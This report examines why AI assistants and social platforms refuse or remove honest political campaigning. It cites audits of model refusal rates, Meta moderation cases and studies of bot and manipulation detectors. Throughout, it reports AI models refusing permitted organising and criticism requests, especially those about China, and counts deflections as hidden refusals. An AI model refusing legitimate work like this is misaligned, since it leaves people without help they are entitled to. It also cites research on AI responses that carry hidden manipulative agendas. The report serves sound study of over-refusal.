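Liu and colleagues also tested whether organising alone made the models more likely to refuse. They added twelve requests with no political content. Six involved organising, such as recruiting volunteers for a library's charity book drive, and six were matching tasks for one person. The US-developed and open-weight models treated the two kinds alike. The Chinese-developed models refused the organising versions 8 percentage points more often, compared with 27 points for the political requests. The 8-point gap amounts to only about two responses, so the exact figure means little, but the difference between 8 and 27 still suggests that these models were reacting to the combination of politics and organisation.

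The team also tested whether the four Chinese-developed models refuse criticism because they mistake it for a call to action, by asking them to label the collective-action potential of the same requests instead of carrying them out. Doubao refused to label 62 of 432 items, all of them about political organising in China. The other three labelled everything and correctly identified political criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Yet the four models had refused 42% of the requests to write such criticism.

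This comparison is imperfect because the labelling test was in Chinese, while the 42% comes from requests in English. A model that can draw a distinction when asked may also fail to apply it during another task. Even so, the result rules out the simplest explanation, that these models cannot tell an opinion from a rally.

The opinion requests were fairly tame. Drafting a statement alone at home goes less far than the tenants' petition, which is meant to collect other people's signatures. A petition drive counts as organising in the design, so the higher rates are the closer match for all three of the tenants' texts. Neither team varied how angry a request sounded, so their results don't show whether an assistant would treat the furious petition differently from the polite letter.

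### The link to Chinese censorship

The contrast between opinion and organising comes from a 2013 study in which the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts examined which social media messages Chinese censors suppress. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, even very harsh criticism of the government could stay online, while the censors disproportionately removed content that might help people act together. A government has reasons to censor this way. It can learn from criticism which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing, whereas plans for a gathering show citizens that others feel as they do, which makes it safer for each of them to turn up.

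The Chinese-developed models partly reproduce this pattern. They refuse requests to help organise more often than requests to express an opinion, whichever side the organisers are on. But they also refuse two-fifths of the requests for criticism, though the censors in the 2013 study would often have left such criticism alone. Censorship of this kind is a poor model for a manipulation filter, because the censor removes a call to gather if it might work, whether or not the organisers are honest about who they are.

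Liu and colleagues can't say whether Chinese regulation caused the pattern, since the models also differ in their training data and in how their developers built them. They cite Pan and Xu's 2026 finding that Chinese-developed models refuse politically sensitive questions substantially more often than others, especially on topics sensitive in China. They also tried to show that this extra caution is specific to politics, but the results were inconclusive. They compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and US models was 18 points wider for the political ones, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

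The paired prompts are more convincing because they compare each model with itself. Kimi produced a detailed plan when asked to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but refused and pointed the user to official channels when the same request named Chinese cities.

When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between organising and opinion hardly changed (29 points instead of 27), while the gap between China and the foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to about 20. But 23% of the political answers in Chinese were deflections, in which the model avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only open refusals would record those answers as help.

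### US-developed models and China

The US-developed models gave 67 refusals in 864 responses, and 66 of those refusals concerned China. Most of the 66 were refusals to help organise for or against a policy. Liu and colleagues' regression results imply that these models refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise against a policy in China and a little under a quarter of the requests to organise in support of one. The models refused none of the same requests when they were set in Chicago or Lyon.

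There are good reasons for caution, but refusing to help is a crude way to protect people. Someone who organises a strike in Shenzhen could go to prison, and an assistant that supplies a schedule and a recruitment plan may be helping them into serious trouble. Several of the refusals in the Oversight Board's audit mention risks of this sort. An assistant could instead explain the danger and let the person decide. People also protest about China from safer places. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane, who break no Australian law by criticising the Chinese or Saudi government and face much less danger, but may find it harder to get an assistant to write a flyer.

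The small open-weight models have a different problem. Their figures imply that they refused between 28% and 44% of the organising requests set in democracies, but did not refuse to help with book drives. This may be the most relevant result in either study for a tenants' group in Europe that runs a small model on its own laptop, perhaps to keep members' names private. However, the result comes from only two models, both from older generations.

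### Campaign messages in ChatGPT

Both teams tested models through developer interfaces. The Washington Post instead used ChatGPT itself during the 2026 US election campaign, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). In late July and early August, reporters asked for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. When they repeated the prompt about a month later, it offered general fundraising language but would not write messages for "a demographic group such as moms".

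The later refusal fits OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate. The Post called the summer's texts an apparent violation of company policy, so by OpenAI's standards the mistake was probably writing them. But a truthful text that a candidate openly sends to mothers is ordinary persuasion, so the refusal is a false positive caused by the rule itself. The Post does not establish what changed between the two answers. OpenAI may have updated the model or tightened its safeguards.

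In another of the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT wrote an email soliciting donations for a named candidate, then refused the same prompt later that day. At least one of those responses must have been wrong, however one reads the rule. A change of policy is a less likely explanation here, and chance variation could account for the difference, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

When an assistant refuses a request only some of the time, a user can try again, as a campaign volunteer might after being refused a donation email. Retrying would not have helped anyone who asked Sonnet for a flyer against Xi Jinping, because it refused all five times. A single attempt can't show whether a refusal is erratic or consistent, which is a reason to trust the Board's five repetitions on this point more than a reporter's one or two tries.

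Campaigns still seem to be using ChatGPT. The Post found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, two of whom said in their filings that they had used it for advertising. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, complained to the newspaper that a campaign is allowed to use ChatGPT to work out a policy on early-childhood education but not to write a post promoting it.

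### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.2 refused 23% of the Board's requests about permissive places, while the US-developed models in the other study, including GPT-5.5, refused no requests set in a democracy. No one has tested which of the many differences between the two studies contributes most to this gap, but some explanations seem more plausible than others.

The wording of the prompts may well explain the difference. The Oversight Board's flyer prompt is two short sentences with no grievance, so the model has to invent accusations against, for example, the House of Lords. The requests that Liu and colleagues wrote run to about 55 words and name a specific policy, and the organising versions stress that everything will be peaceful and lawful. An organiser who explains about the mould, the two winters and the city council might therefore be refused less often than one who types "make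 me a flyer against the council".

The target probably matters as well. A quarter of the Board's requests targeted a named leader, and several models cited rules against criticising individual leaders. Liu and colleagues asked only about policies. The Board chose not to analyse its four kinds of target separately in this first study, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The teams also counted refusals differently. The Board counted a flyer that stayed neutral or praised its target as a refusal, because the user had asked for criticism. Liu and colleagues counted only open refusals in their main figures. The Board's broader definition would make its rates somewhat higher even if the models had behaved identically.

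System prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's request, can't explain why the Board found more refusals than Liu and colleagues did. The Board told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which should have made refusals rarer, while Liu and colleagues gave no such instruction. The Board also switched off the extra safety filters that its cloud providers offer, so a product that keeps them on might block more than these figures show.

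The choice of task can greatly lower the refusal rate. The AI Watchman study monitored refusals by asking models to repeat text from Wikipedia, and found rates of only 1.2% to 3.9%. Repeating an encyclopaedia article doesn't require a model to take a side, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models refuse to write petitions.

Refusal rates also differed between versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.1, which the Board tested, dates from August 2025, when Anthropic's usage policy still banned advocacy for a political position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out two weeks after the new policy took effect. Opus 4.1 refused about 55% of the requests about permissive places, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 16%. In Liu and colleagues' later study, Opus 4.7 refused none of the requests set in democracies. This is roughly what one would expect if Claude models kept some of the refusal behavior they learned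 under the old ban and later lost it. The evidence is only suggestive, because Opus and Sonnet are different product lines, the Opus 4.7 figure comes from different prompts, and Anthropic must have done much of Sonnet 4.5's training before the policy changed.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the percentages describe models that many people no longer use. A current assistant may refuse more or less often. The sensitivity to China seems more likely to persist than any single figure, since it appeared in both studies and in models from several companies.

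*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that audits typically ignore what a chatbot remembers from earlier conversations. In the last days before the November midterms, the researchers had 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates, voting advice and local news rather than requests for advocacy, but the same method would suit the tenants' case. When asked for forty letters to the council, ChatGPT might respond differently to an organiser who has spent weeks asking it about mould, asthma and housing law than to a stranger with a new account.

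## How do social platforms come to remove protest posts and genuine campaigns?

If an assistant refuses to write the tenants' call to gather, the tenants can write it themselves in ten minutes, but the platform where they post it may remove it. The best-documented removals of protest posts come from Facebook and Instagram, because Meta's Oversight Board publishes detailed decisions on individual posts. In these cases, Meta mostly removed posts as hate speech, threats or spam, and seldom accused the people who wrote them of manipulation. Of those rules, only the spam rule, which covers attempts to mislead people to get views, is close to a rule against manipulation.

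### From the first flag to the last appeal

In July 2022, a news outlet critical of the Cuban government posted an Instagram video of a woman urging other women to join her in the streets. A year earlier, Cuba had seen some of the largest protests in its recent history, and a young man had just died in an incident involving the police. The woman called Cuban men "rats", and mares carrying chamber pots, for failing to defend the people whom the state was repressing. The Oversight Board's *Call for women's protest in Cuba* (2023) records what happened to the video:

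1. A week after the outlet posted it, a classifier for hostile speech flagged it and sent it to a human moderator.
2. The next day, the moderator decided that it broke Meta's hate speech rule, which forbids comparing people of one sex to animals that a culture regards as inferior.
3. The account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts extra review, so the video stayed up in the meantime. A moderator in that programme agreed with the first on 12 July. Because of a backlog, the next one did not reach the case until 24 February 2023, but also agreed, and Meta removed the video that day.
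4. The outlet appealed at once. Two days later a moderator rejected the appeal, and no policy or subject specialist saw it. Meta also gave the account a strike, a mark that can lead to restrictions.
5. The outlet went to the Oversight Board, which overturned the removal in October 2023, fifteen months after the post.

The classifier flagged the video first, but human reviewers then agreed with it four times. Taken literally, the video compares men to rats, and the Board conceded that an overly literal reader could find a violation. But Meta's rule allows criticism of how people behaved in a specific historical event, and the Board read the insults as an attempt to shame men into joining the protests.

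In the same month that it removed the protester's video appeal, Meta reported on an astroturfing network linked to the Cuban government. The network used 363 Facebook accounts, 72 Instagram accounts and hundreds of pages and groups to make support for the government look widespread. Meta removed the video under a different rule from the one it applied to the network.

Platforms sometimes close appeals that nobody has read. In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, with the protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei". According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), another user reported the post as hate speech, and a moderator removed it under the rule against violence and incitement. The strike stopped the author from creating posts for seven days and from posting or commenting in groups for thirty,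 but Meta told them only about the first restriction. An automated system closed the appeal without review, which Meta blamed in its notice on a shortage of reviewers during the pandemic.

Meta restored the post in August, after the Board took up the case. By then both restrictions had expired, and the National Day of Hijab and Chastity, an official celebration around which critics of compulsory veiling often protest, had passed.

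It is hard to tell from outside why a platform has suspended an account. Human Rights Watch, which collected complaints about Facebook and Instagram in late 2023, describes the case of Leila Warah, a West Bank correspondent for the news site Mondoweiss. Instagram suspended her account, restored it after Mondoweiss publicised the case, then suspended and restored it again. Meta said it had locked certain other accounts that posted about Palestine because they showed signs of hacking, which would make those suspensions a security measure rather than a judgement on speech. The Oversight Board has mostly dealt with individual posts, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the Board would for the first time review the company's approach to disabling accounts.

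Reduced reach is even harder to confirm, because Meta often doesn't tell people about it. Several hundred users told Human Rights Watch that Meta was showing their posts to fewer people. Some had before-and-after screenshots, but many relied on a hunch or a sudden drop in views. A drop in views can also have a technical cause. On 18 October 2023, Meta said it had fixed a bug that sharply reduced the reach of Instagram Stories containing re-shared posts, but users kept reporting the problem afterward.

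### Mistakes and deliberate policy

In the Cuban case, Meta misapplied its own rule. In the Iranian case, the moderator followed Meta's internal guidance, which differed from the public rules, so the Board said the removal was not an "enforcement error". In the Board's view, the slogan meant "down with Khamenei" and did not break the public rule.

Meta at first held that the post broke the rule. It restored the post only under its newsworthiness allowance, which lets violating content stay up if the public interest outweighs the harm. Ordinary moderators cannot grant this exception, and Meta used it just 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022. After the decision, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, Meta accepted that the slogan was a normal part of political speech in the Iranian protests. It also said it had limited ability to know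 what people intended. That is a fair point, and the Board thought no universal rule on "death to" slogans was possible. The Board would not treat "marg bar Salman Rushdie" the same way, given the fatwa against the novelist and the recent attempt on his life.

The Oversight Board's *Colombia protests* concerns a 22-second video from May 2021 in which marchers chanted against President Iván Duque and his tax reform. They once used a Spanish slur for gay men that was on Facebook's list of banned words. Human reviewers removed the video and rejected an appeal. The Board agreed that the video, on its face, broke the rule and that Facebook had good reason to ban the slur. It still overturned the removal because the video showed an important moment in national politics and qualified for the newsworthiness allowance. Facebook had not considered the allowance at the time because the moderators who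 first saw the post had not escalated it. Facebook did not publish its criteria for escalating posts.

Meta has also built over-removal into its rule on dangerous organisations and individuals. Human Rights Watch examined the rule in 2023 and found that it allowed neutral discussion of banned groups but required moderators to remove a post if its author's intention was unclear. Human Rights Watch documented hundreds of cases in which Meta removed neutral mentions of Hamas. Meta had earlier used the same rule to remove a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, but the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reversed that decision.

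Facebook made a more openly deliberate choice in April 2020, when it removed event pages for some protests against coronavirus lockdowns in the United States, saying it would not host events that defied government rules on social distancing. Many of the organisers were conservatives, and they complained, much as left-wing activists do when their posts disappear, that a private company had stopped them from calling people together. Facebook understood what the pages were and removed them because of the gatherings they announced. It would have had the same reason to remove the tenants' call to city hall that spring.

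Some of Meta's current rules also name political movements. In March 2026 the company said it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it appeared with "content-level threat signals". Under that rule, a poster for a peaceful antifascist march should stay up unless the classifier wrongly flags an angry slogan as a threat.

Meta removed the Cuban woman's video although she deceived nobody, yet deceptive posts can stay up. In March 2025, days after the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was extradited to the Netherlands, a video appeared on Facebook that seemed to show a rally there in his support. The footage was of a protest in Serbia, with chants of "Duterte" and a Filipino protest song added to the soundtrack. Gülen (2025) reports in *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* that the Oversight Board ruled Meta was right to leave the video up. The video is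 manipulation by the definition used here, because it invents a crowd of supporters.

### Slogans removed as spam

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch publicly asked for evidence that social media companies were suppressing content of any viewpoint about Israel and Palestine. It reviewed 1,285 reports and accepted 1,050 as evidence of unjustified restrictions of peaceful speech on Facebook and Instagram. When Meta gave a reason, it most often cited spam.

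Hundreds of the cases involved comments such as "Free Palestine", "Ceasefire Now", "Stop the Genocide" and "From the river to the sea". One user said Instagram took a few hours to remove comments as spam at first, but removed them almost instantly the next day. Eventually the user could no longer like news posts about Palestine or reply to comments on their own posts. In more than 300 cases, people showed that they couldn't appeal, often because the appeal button did nothing. Dozens of users had trouble sharing or commenting on Human Rights Watch's request for evidence, which Instagram flagged as spam.

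The slogans are "clearly not spam" in meaning, as Human Rights Watch says, but spam filters also look at behaviour. Someone who writes "Ceasefire Now" under fifty posts in an evening, while thousands of others do the same, behaves much like an account in a spam network. Human Rights Watch does not report how often each person had posted, so we can't tell from its cases whether Meta's systems reacted to the words, the repetition or both. That October, Meta had also temporarily lowered its threshold for acting against borderline content so that it would recommend less of it, which made mistakes more likely.

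In September 2024, the Oversight Board found that three posts containing the most disputed slogan, "From the River to the Sea", broke none of Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement or dangerous organisations (Human Rights Watch, 2024). But the Board was judging what the phrase meant, so its ruling doesn't help people whose comments Meta removes because many identical ones were posted in a short time.

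### How detectors look for bots

Platforms keep the details of their detection systems private, partly so that spammers can't learn to evade them. Much of what outsiders know comes from researchers' own tools. Botometer, for years the most popular, estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* describes how it drew on more than a thousand features of an account, including its profile, its network of friends, and the timing, language and emotion of its posts. It scored each account from 0 (probably human) to 1 (probably a bot), and researchers chose their own cut-off.

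Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the tool on 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be human or bot, or that they trusted earlier researchers to have labelled correctly. They deliberately included easy cases. Many of the human accounts were official accounts of members of the US Congress or the German parliament, and many of the bots were identified as bots in their profiles. They recorded each account's score daily for three months in 2019.

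In the first test, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 93% of the time when the humans were US politicians and the bots were mostly English-language. Guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to 77% when German politicians replaced the Americans. Scores also changed over time, so an account could count as human one week and as a bot the next.

These figures overstate how well the tool would work in practice, because most accounts belong to people. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans (both numbers are invented). Among 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots, it flags 120 bots and 85 people, which gives a precision of 59%. If only 50 are bots, the same detector flags 40 bots and 95 people, so precision drops to 30% and most of the flagged accounts belong to real people.

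Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore rebalanced their data so that 15% of accounts were bots, an earlier estimate of the share on Twitter. They averaged Botometer's precision over the range from catching almost no bots to catching all of them. The average was 79% for the US politicians and 30% for the German ones. Fake accounts may make up less than 15% of accounts on Facebook. Meta (2026) estimated that they made up about 4% of the people active each day in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

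This evidence concerns a related error, in which a research tool, Botometer, mistakes a person for a bot. The version tested is now old, Botometer never removed posts, and platforms can use login records that outside researchers don't have. But the same arithmetic applies to any detector that looks for something rare.

### Why a real campaign can look like a fake one

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) examined 1,140 coordinated bots and 1,140 genuine accounts, and found that the bots could appear normal individually but behaved very much like one another. Many newer detectors therefore look for groups of accounts that are suspiciously alike. These detectors may also flag tenants who campaign together, because people in a campaign behave alike too.

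Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, show how such a detector works. They started with 4.5 million tweets from about 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from October to December 2023, and looked for accounts that shared the same things:

- They recorded which hashtags, links, words and images each account posted, and whom it retweeted.
- For each of these five signals, they dropped items that fewer than five accounts had used, and accounts with fewer than five different items.
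- They gave every pair of accounts a similarity score, in which a rare shared item counts for more than a common one.
- They kept only the most similar one in 100,000 pairs and joined them into groups. A strong match on any one signal was enough to link two accounts.

Other detectors add timing, and treat accounts that repeatedly post within moments of each other as linked.

If the forty tenants posted their template letter on X, they could look very suspicious under this test. They would share a hashtag, a link to the petition and a photograph of the mould, and each would count heavily because hardly anyone outside the building would post it. A single post might be enough, since the letter contains far more than five different words. Two neighbours who had posted nothing but the letter would get the highest possible similarity score for wording. A neighbour who also posted every day about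 football and the weather would look less suspicious, if the detector counted those posts. The people most at risk would be those who rarely post and joined in only because of the mould.

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) uses a simpler test, counting posts as coordinated when several accounts repeat identical or nearly identical text. It covers 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X, which produced 495 million coordinated posts between May 2024 and March 2026. That total is far beyond any tenants' group, but it averages only about one post per account per day. A keen volunteer in a hashtag drive could post that often, so a simple limit on each account's posting rate would not reliably separate volunteers from accounts in the coordinated network.

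Elmas and colleagues also examined what the coordinated groups they detected were doing. They found eleven groups with a total of 541 accounts, and checked the claims in 191 of the groups' most widely shared posts. Twelve were misleading, all from three groups. The other groups mainly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Toxic or emotional language did not help predict which posts were misleading. A platform that removed all eleven groups for coordination would have silenced a lot of advocacy to stop a small number of misleading posts.

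This study comes closer than most to separating harmful coordination from ordinary coordination, but it doesn't quite separate real campaigns from fake ones. The researchers checked whether the posts were misleading, not whether the account holders were who they said they were. Some of the advocacy groups may have been one person who sincerely believed in the cause and ran thirty accounts. That would be astroturfing even if every post was true, but detecting it would require the platform's login records.

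Even with those records, real and fake campaigns can overlap. Meta's 2026 report describes a Chinese covert network aimed at Taiwan that asked people to send in their grievances about domestic affairs. A Taiwanese tenant who sent it a genuine complaint about mould would have helped a fake campaign without knowing it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a change to the company's rules on inauthentic behaviour so that genuine communities, pages and groups could stay on its services if a covert operation had targeted or co-opted them without their involvement. The change suggests that Meta had sometimes acted against such groups, though it gave no number.

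### How often platforms get it wrong

The cases above don't show how often platforms make these mistakes, because calculating an error rate also requires the total number of peaceful posts. If the 1,050 cases that Human Rights Watch accepted came from ten thousand such posts, Meta's filters were very inaccurate, but if they came from a hundred million, the filters were rather accurate. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Meta left a significant amount of pro-Palestinian speech online.

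A collection of reported cases also can't show how removals are split between viewpoints. All but one of the 1,050 cases Human Rights Watch collected involved support for Palestinians, but people sent them in after a public appeal, and the organization cautions that the split may not reflect removals overall. The Oversight Board's cases are even less typical, because someone had to appeal and the Board then had to choose the case from many others.

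Reset.Tech Australia's *Is content over- or under-moderated in the Voice referendum debate?* (2023) examined ordinary posts instead of complaints, shortly before Australians voted on whether to create an Indigenous advisory body called the Voice. The researchers took the latest 200 #VoteYes posts and the latest 200 #VoteNo posts from each of Facebook and X, 800 in all. Every week for four weeks, they checked whether each post had disappeared, received a warning label or abruptly stopped gaining views. They then tried to work out who had removed the posts that disappeared.

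| | Posts followed | Posts that vanished | Possible wrongful removals | #VoteYes | #VoteNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 400 | 24 | 1 (0.25%) | 0 | 1 |
| X | 400 | 12 | 8 (2%) | 1 | 7 |

Most of the Facebook posts had probably disappeared because the people who posted them deleted them or made their accounts private, or because the moderators of a Facebook group took them down. The only warning label in the sample was on a false claim that Australia had two constitutions. Reset.Tech Australia regards its percentages as overestimates, because it counted doubtful cases against the platforms. Five of the seven #VoteNo posts on X came from three accounts that X had suspended, possibly for reasons unconnected with those posts, so the seven may not be evidence of viewpoint skew.

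The true rates could also be higher. A post had to be online to enter the sample, so the researchers could not see anything that a filter had blocked at once. On Facebook, they could track views only for videos. But the posts were open political advocacy, so this is one of the few direct measurements of how often platforms remove it, for whatever reason. In a second test, which included TikTok, the researchers followed posts containing false claims about the referendum and reported them to the platforms. Between 75% and 100% stayed up without a label or any sign of reduced reach, depending on the platform and the claim. During this referendum, platforms failed much more often by leaving falsehoods up than by removing honest campaigning.

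York (2022) complained in *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm* that companies published very little about their mistakes. Meta has since become more open. In January 2025, it announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong. That estimate, repeated in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), excludes its action against large spam attacks.

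Meta then reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half by early 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the first figure, and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. If a company removes half as much, it will make about half as many mistakes even if its judgement is no better. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, adds that Meta had changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech, which makes its figures a poor guide to what was happening on the platforms.

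Precision is more informative, because removing less content doesn't by itself improve it. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. That meant more than 36.5 million wrongly flagged items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. In the next quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled false positives. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave average precision of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

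Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. That is close to a false positive rate, since nearly all posts are legitimate. But the total includes hundreds of billions of holiday photos, birthday greetings and other posts that filters are unlikely to flag, so the percentage is a poor measure of the risk that a call for a demonstration will be wrongly removed.

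Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having people check whether a sample of the content it acted against broke its policies. By Meta's original reading, the Iranian post did break them, so its removal would have counted as correct. Meta also doesn't publish a separate figure for political or protest content. If protest posts made up one in a hundred removals, Meta could have wrongly removed every one of them and still reported a precision of 91%.

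## Why do filters confuse emotional or organised advocacy with manipulation?

Honest campaigners and manipulators often use the same words, so a filter that checks only the words has little basis for telling them apart. In experiments, language models over-react to alarming vocabulary and often misjudge what the writer means by it, though those experiments mostly concern sexist abuse, harmful content and AI-written articles, not petitions. Datasets that treat ordinary campaigning as suspect may also contribute, but how much is less certain, because no direct evidence links a blocked petition to any of them. If manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms, and a company that worries more about missing a forgery than about blocking a genuine letter has a reason to accept them.

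### Labels that fit honest campaigns

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so the labels largely determine what it flags. Much of the work on political text goes back to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019), for which experts marked every phrase in 451 news articles that used one of 18 propaganda techniques. These include loaded language (words with strong emotional implications), appeals to fear, slogans, repetition and "bandwagon" appeals to do what everyone else is doing. Loaded language made up about a third of the 7,485 marked phrases. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a later competition with a shorter list of techniques, illustrates loaded language with a headline that begins "Outrage as Donald Trump suggests injecting disinfectant".

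The 2019 team chose only techniques that an annotator can recognise from the text alone. This made the job manageable, though it still took 395 hours. It also meant leaving out card stacking, which is presenting only the facts that favour one side. For the same reason, the labels can't show whether the mould in the tenants' building is real or whether the people complaining about it exist. A sentence about children who cough all night gets the same label whether a worried parent or a paid agent with no children wrote it.

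In their 2026 dataset, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, use a longer list of 25 techniques in six groups. They call one group "Manipulative Wording" and another simply "Call", for text that encourages people to act or think in a particular way. Their definitions would probably label the tenants' case like this:

| Text | What it contains | Likely label |
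|---|---|---|
| Furious petition | Children who cough through the night | Appeal to Pity |
| Furious petition | Councillors who ought to be ashamed | Questioning the Reputation, Loaded Language |
| Template letter | A paragraph on asthma, if it cites a lung specialist | Appeal to Authority |
| Call to gather | Forty of the sixty households have promised to come | Appeal to Popularity |
| Landlord's forged letters | Polite notes from invented tenants who say that their flats are dry | None |

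Some of these labels are open to argument. An appeal to pity is supposed to replace evidence, but the tenants offer the coughing as evidence. Citing a genuine expert, however, does count as an appeal to authority, even though Piskorski and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fallacious. They illustrate another label, "Appeal to Time", with lines from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech about now being the time "to make real the promises of democracy".

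All this is reasonable as a description of rhetoric. Politicians often use these techniques. Piskorski and colleagues found at least one in 50% of sentences from Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46% from Polish ones, although they had picked debates on contested subjects such as abortion and military aid. The labels become a problem when people treat them as evidence of manipulation, and the researchers encourage this by recommending their corpus to people who work on detecting "manipulative content". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation much more narrowly, as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. An annotator would need to know a good deal about the speaker to apply that definition.

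People also disagree about the labels. Before Da San Martino and colleagues' trained annotators discussed their answers, agreement within the two pairs on which phrases to mark was only 0.30 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect, mostly because one person had missed a phrase that the other had marked. In an earlier trial, untrained annotators seldom recognised propaganda they agreed with. A tenant and a landlord might therefore label the same petition quite differently, which would change what a classifier learns from it.

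### What detectors do with legitimate text

Some detectors have these labels built in. *ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a disinformation detector that scores each text on the six groups of persuasion techniques, five emotions, and six roles that a story can give the people in it. The paper classes the five emotions (fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness) as "emotional manipulation". The roles include "Marginalized Sufferers" and "Institutional Toxins". Judging by those names, the petition might score highly on anger and anxiety, with the children as the sufferers and the council as the toxic institution.

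The detector analyses the text as well as the scores and learns from examples how much weight to give each score, so high scores alone don't determine its classification. It beat the rival systems overall on five collections of posts and articles. But its task was to separate disinformation from reliable information, so the results don't show how it would classify an honest petition.

Classifiers can learn to treat anger as a warning sign even when nobody lists it as one. Krishnamurthy, Gupta and Yang (2020), in *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, found that loaded language and slogans in news articles tended to occur with more intense anger, fear and sadness. Surprisingly, passages labelled as appeals to fear showed the opposite pattern. A model trained on such data could reduce its errors by treating an angry tone as a clue to loaded language or slogans.

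In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) report that their propaganda detector had a precision of 98% on its test articles. They then asked three AI models to write both propaganda and ordinary articles on a series of topics. The detector flagged none of GPT-4o's ordinary articles, but it flagged 14.4% of those by Llama 3.1 and 24.5% of those by Mistral Small 3.

Some of those flags may have been correct, since a model asked for a neutral article can still write a slanted one. Human annotators agreed with the detector on at least 90 out of 100 articles in each batch of Llama's writing they checked. The evidence that rhetoric caused the flags is also mixed. Llama's flagged articles contained slightly more propaganda techniques than its unflagged ones (2.6 on average, against 2.2), but for Mistral the difference could easily be due to chance.

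The errors of the team's second classifier, which looks for individual techniques, are easier to interpret. It flagged phrases such as "our community" and "our state" as flag-waving regardless of context, even in "So thankful to be safe; praying for our state following the earthquake." It flagged a report of low sugar prices as loaded language because it described the prices as "languishing". It could also mistake quotation for abuse, as when a reporter noted that fans had called a goalkeeper useless. The tenants' petition would almost certainly mention their community and may well quote the landlord's insults, so it could trigger both kinds of error.

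Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, come closer to testing false verdicts of manipulation, though they studied AI models' responses rather than campaigners' messages. They had models produce responses with and without ten kinds of hidden agenda, including political and emotional manipulation, and tested whether classifiers could tell them apart. The classifiers often flagged harmless responses that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. They also failed when a familiar kind of manipulation appeared in a new context. For several kinds of agenda, the classifiers' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of real cases found, fell below 0.15. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise particular topics and phrases more than manipulation itself.

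Srivastav and colleagues' list of hidden agendas also includes "safetyism", in which an AI system blocks legitimate requests as unsafe. By that standard, an assistant that wrongly refused to help with the tenants' petition because it seemed manipulative would be manipulating the tenants.

Identifying the exact technique is even harder. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents a tool that highlights sentences containing any of 23 persuasion techniques, with an average F1 of about 0.24 across techniques. General-purpose models don't necessarily do better. Piskorski and colleagues tested whether five of them, including GPT-4.1 mini, could detect sentences containing a "Call", the group of techniques that seems closest to the tenants' invitation to city hall, and F1 scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. Scores that low could come from missed cases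 as well as false alarms, but a detector with such scores is a poor basis for blocking anything. The browser tool leaves the decision to the user, who can hide the less certain highlights with a slider.

### Campaign work in safety benchmarks

AI developers and researchers also test assistants with lists of requests that a safe model should refuse. If such a list includes ordinary political work, an assistant that helps with it gets a worse safety score than one that refuses.

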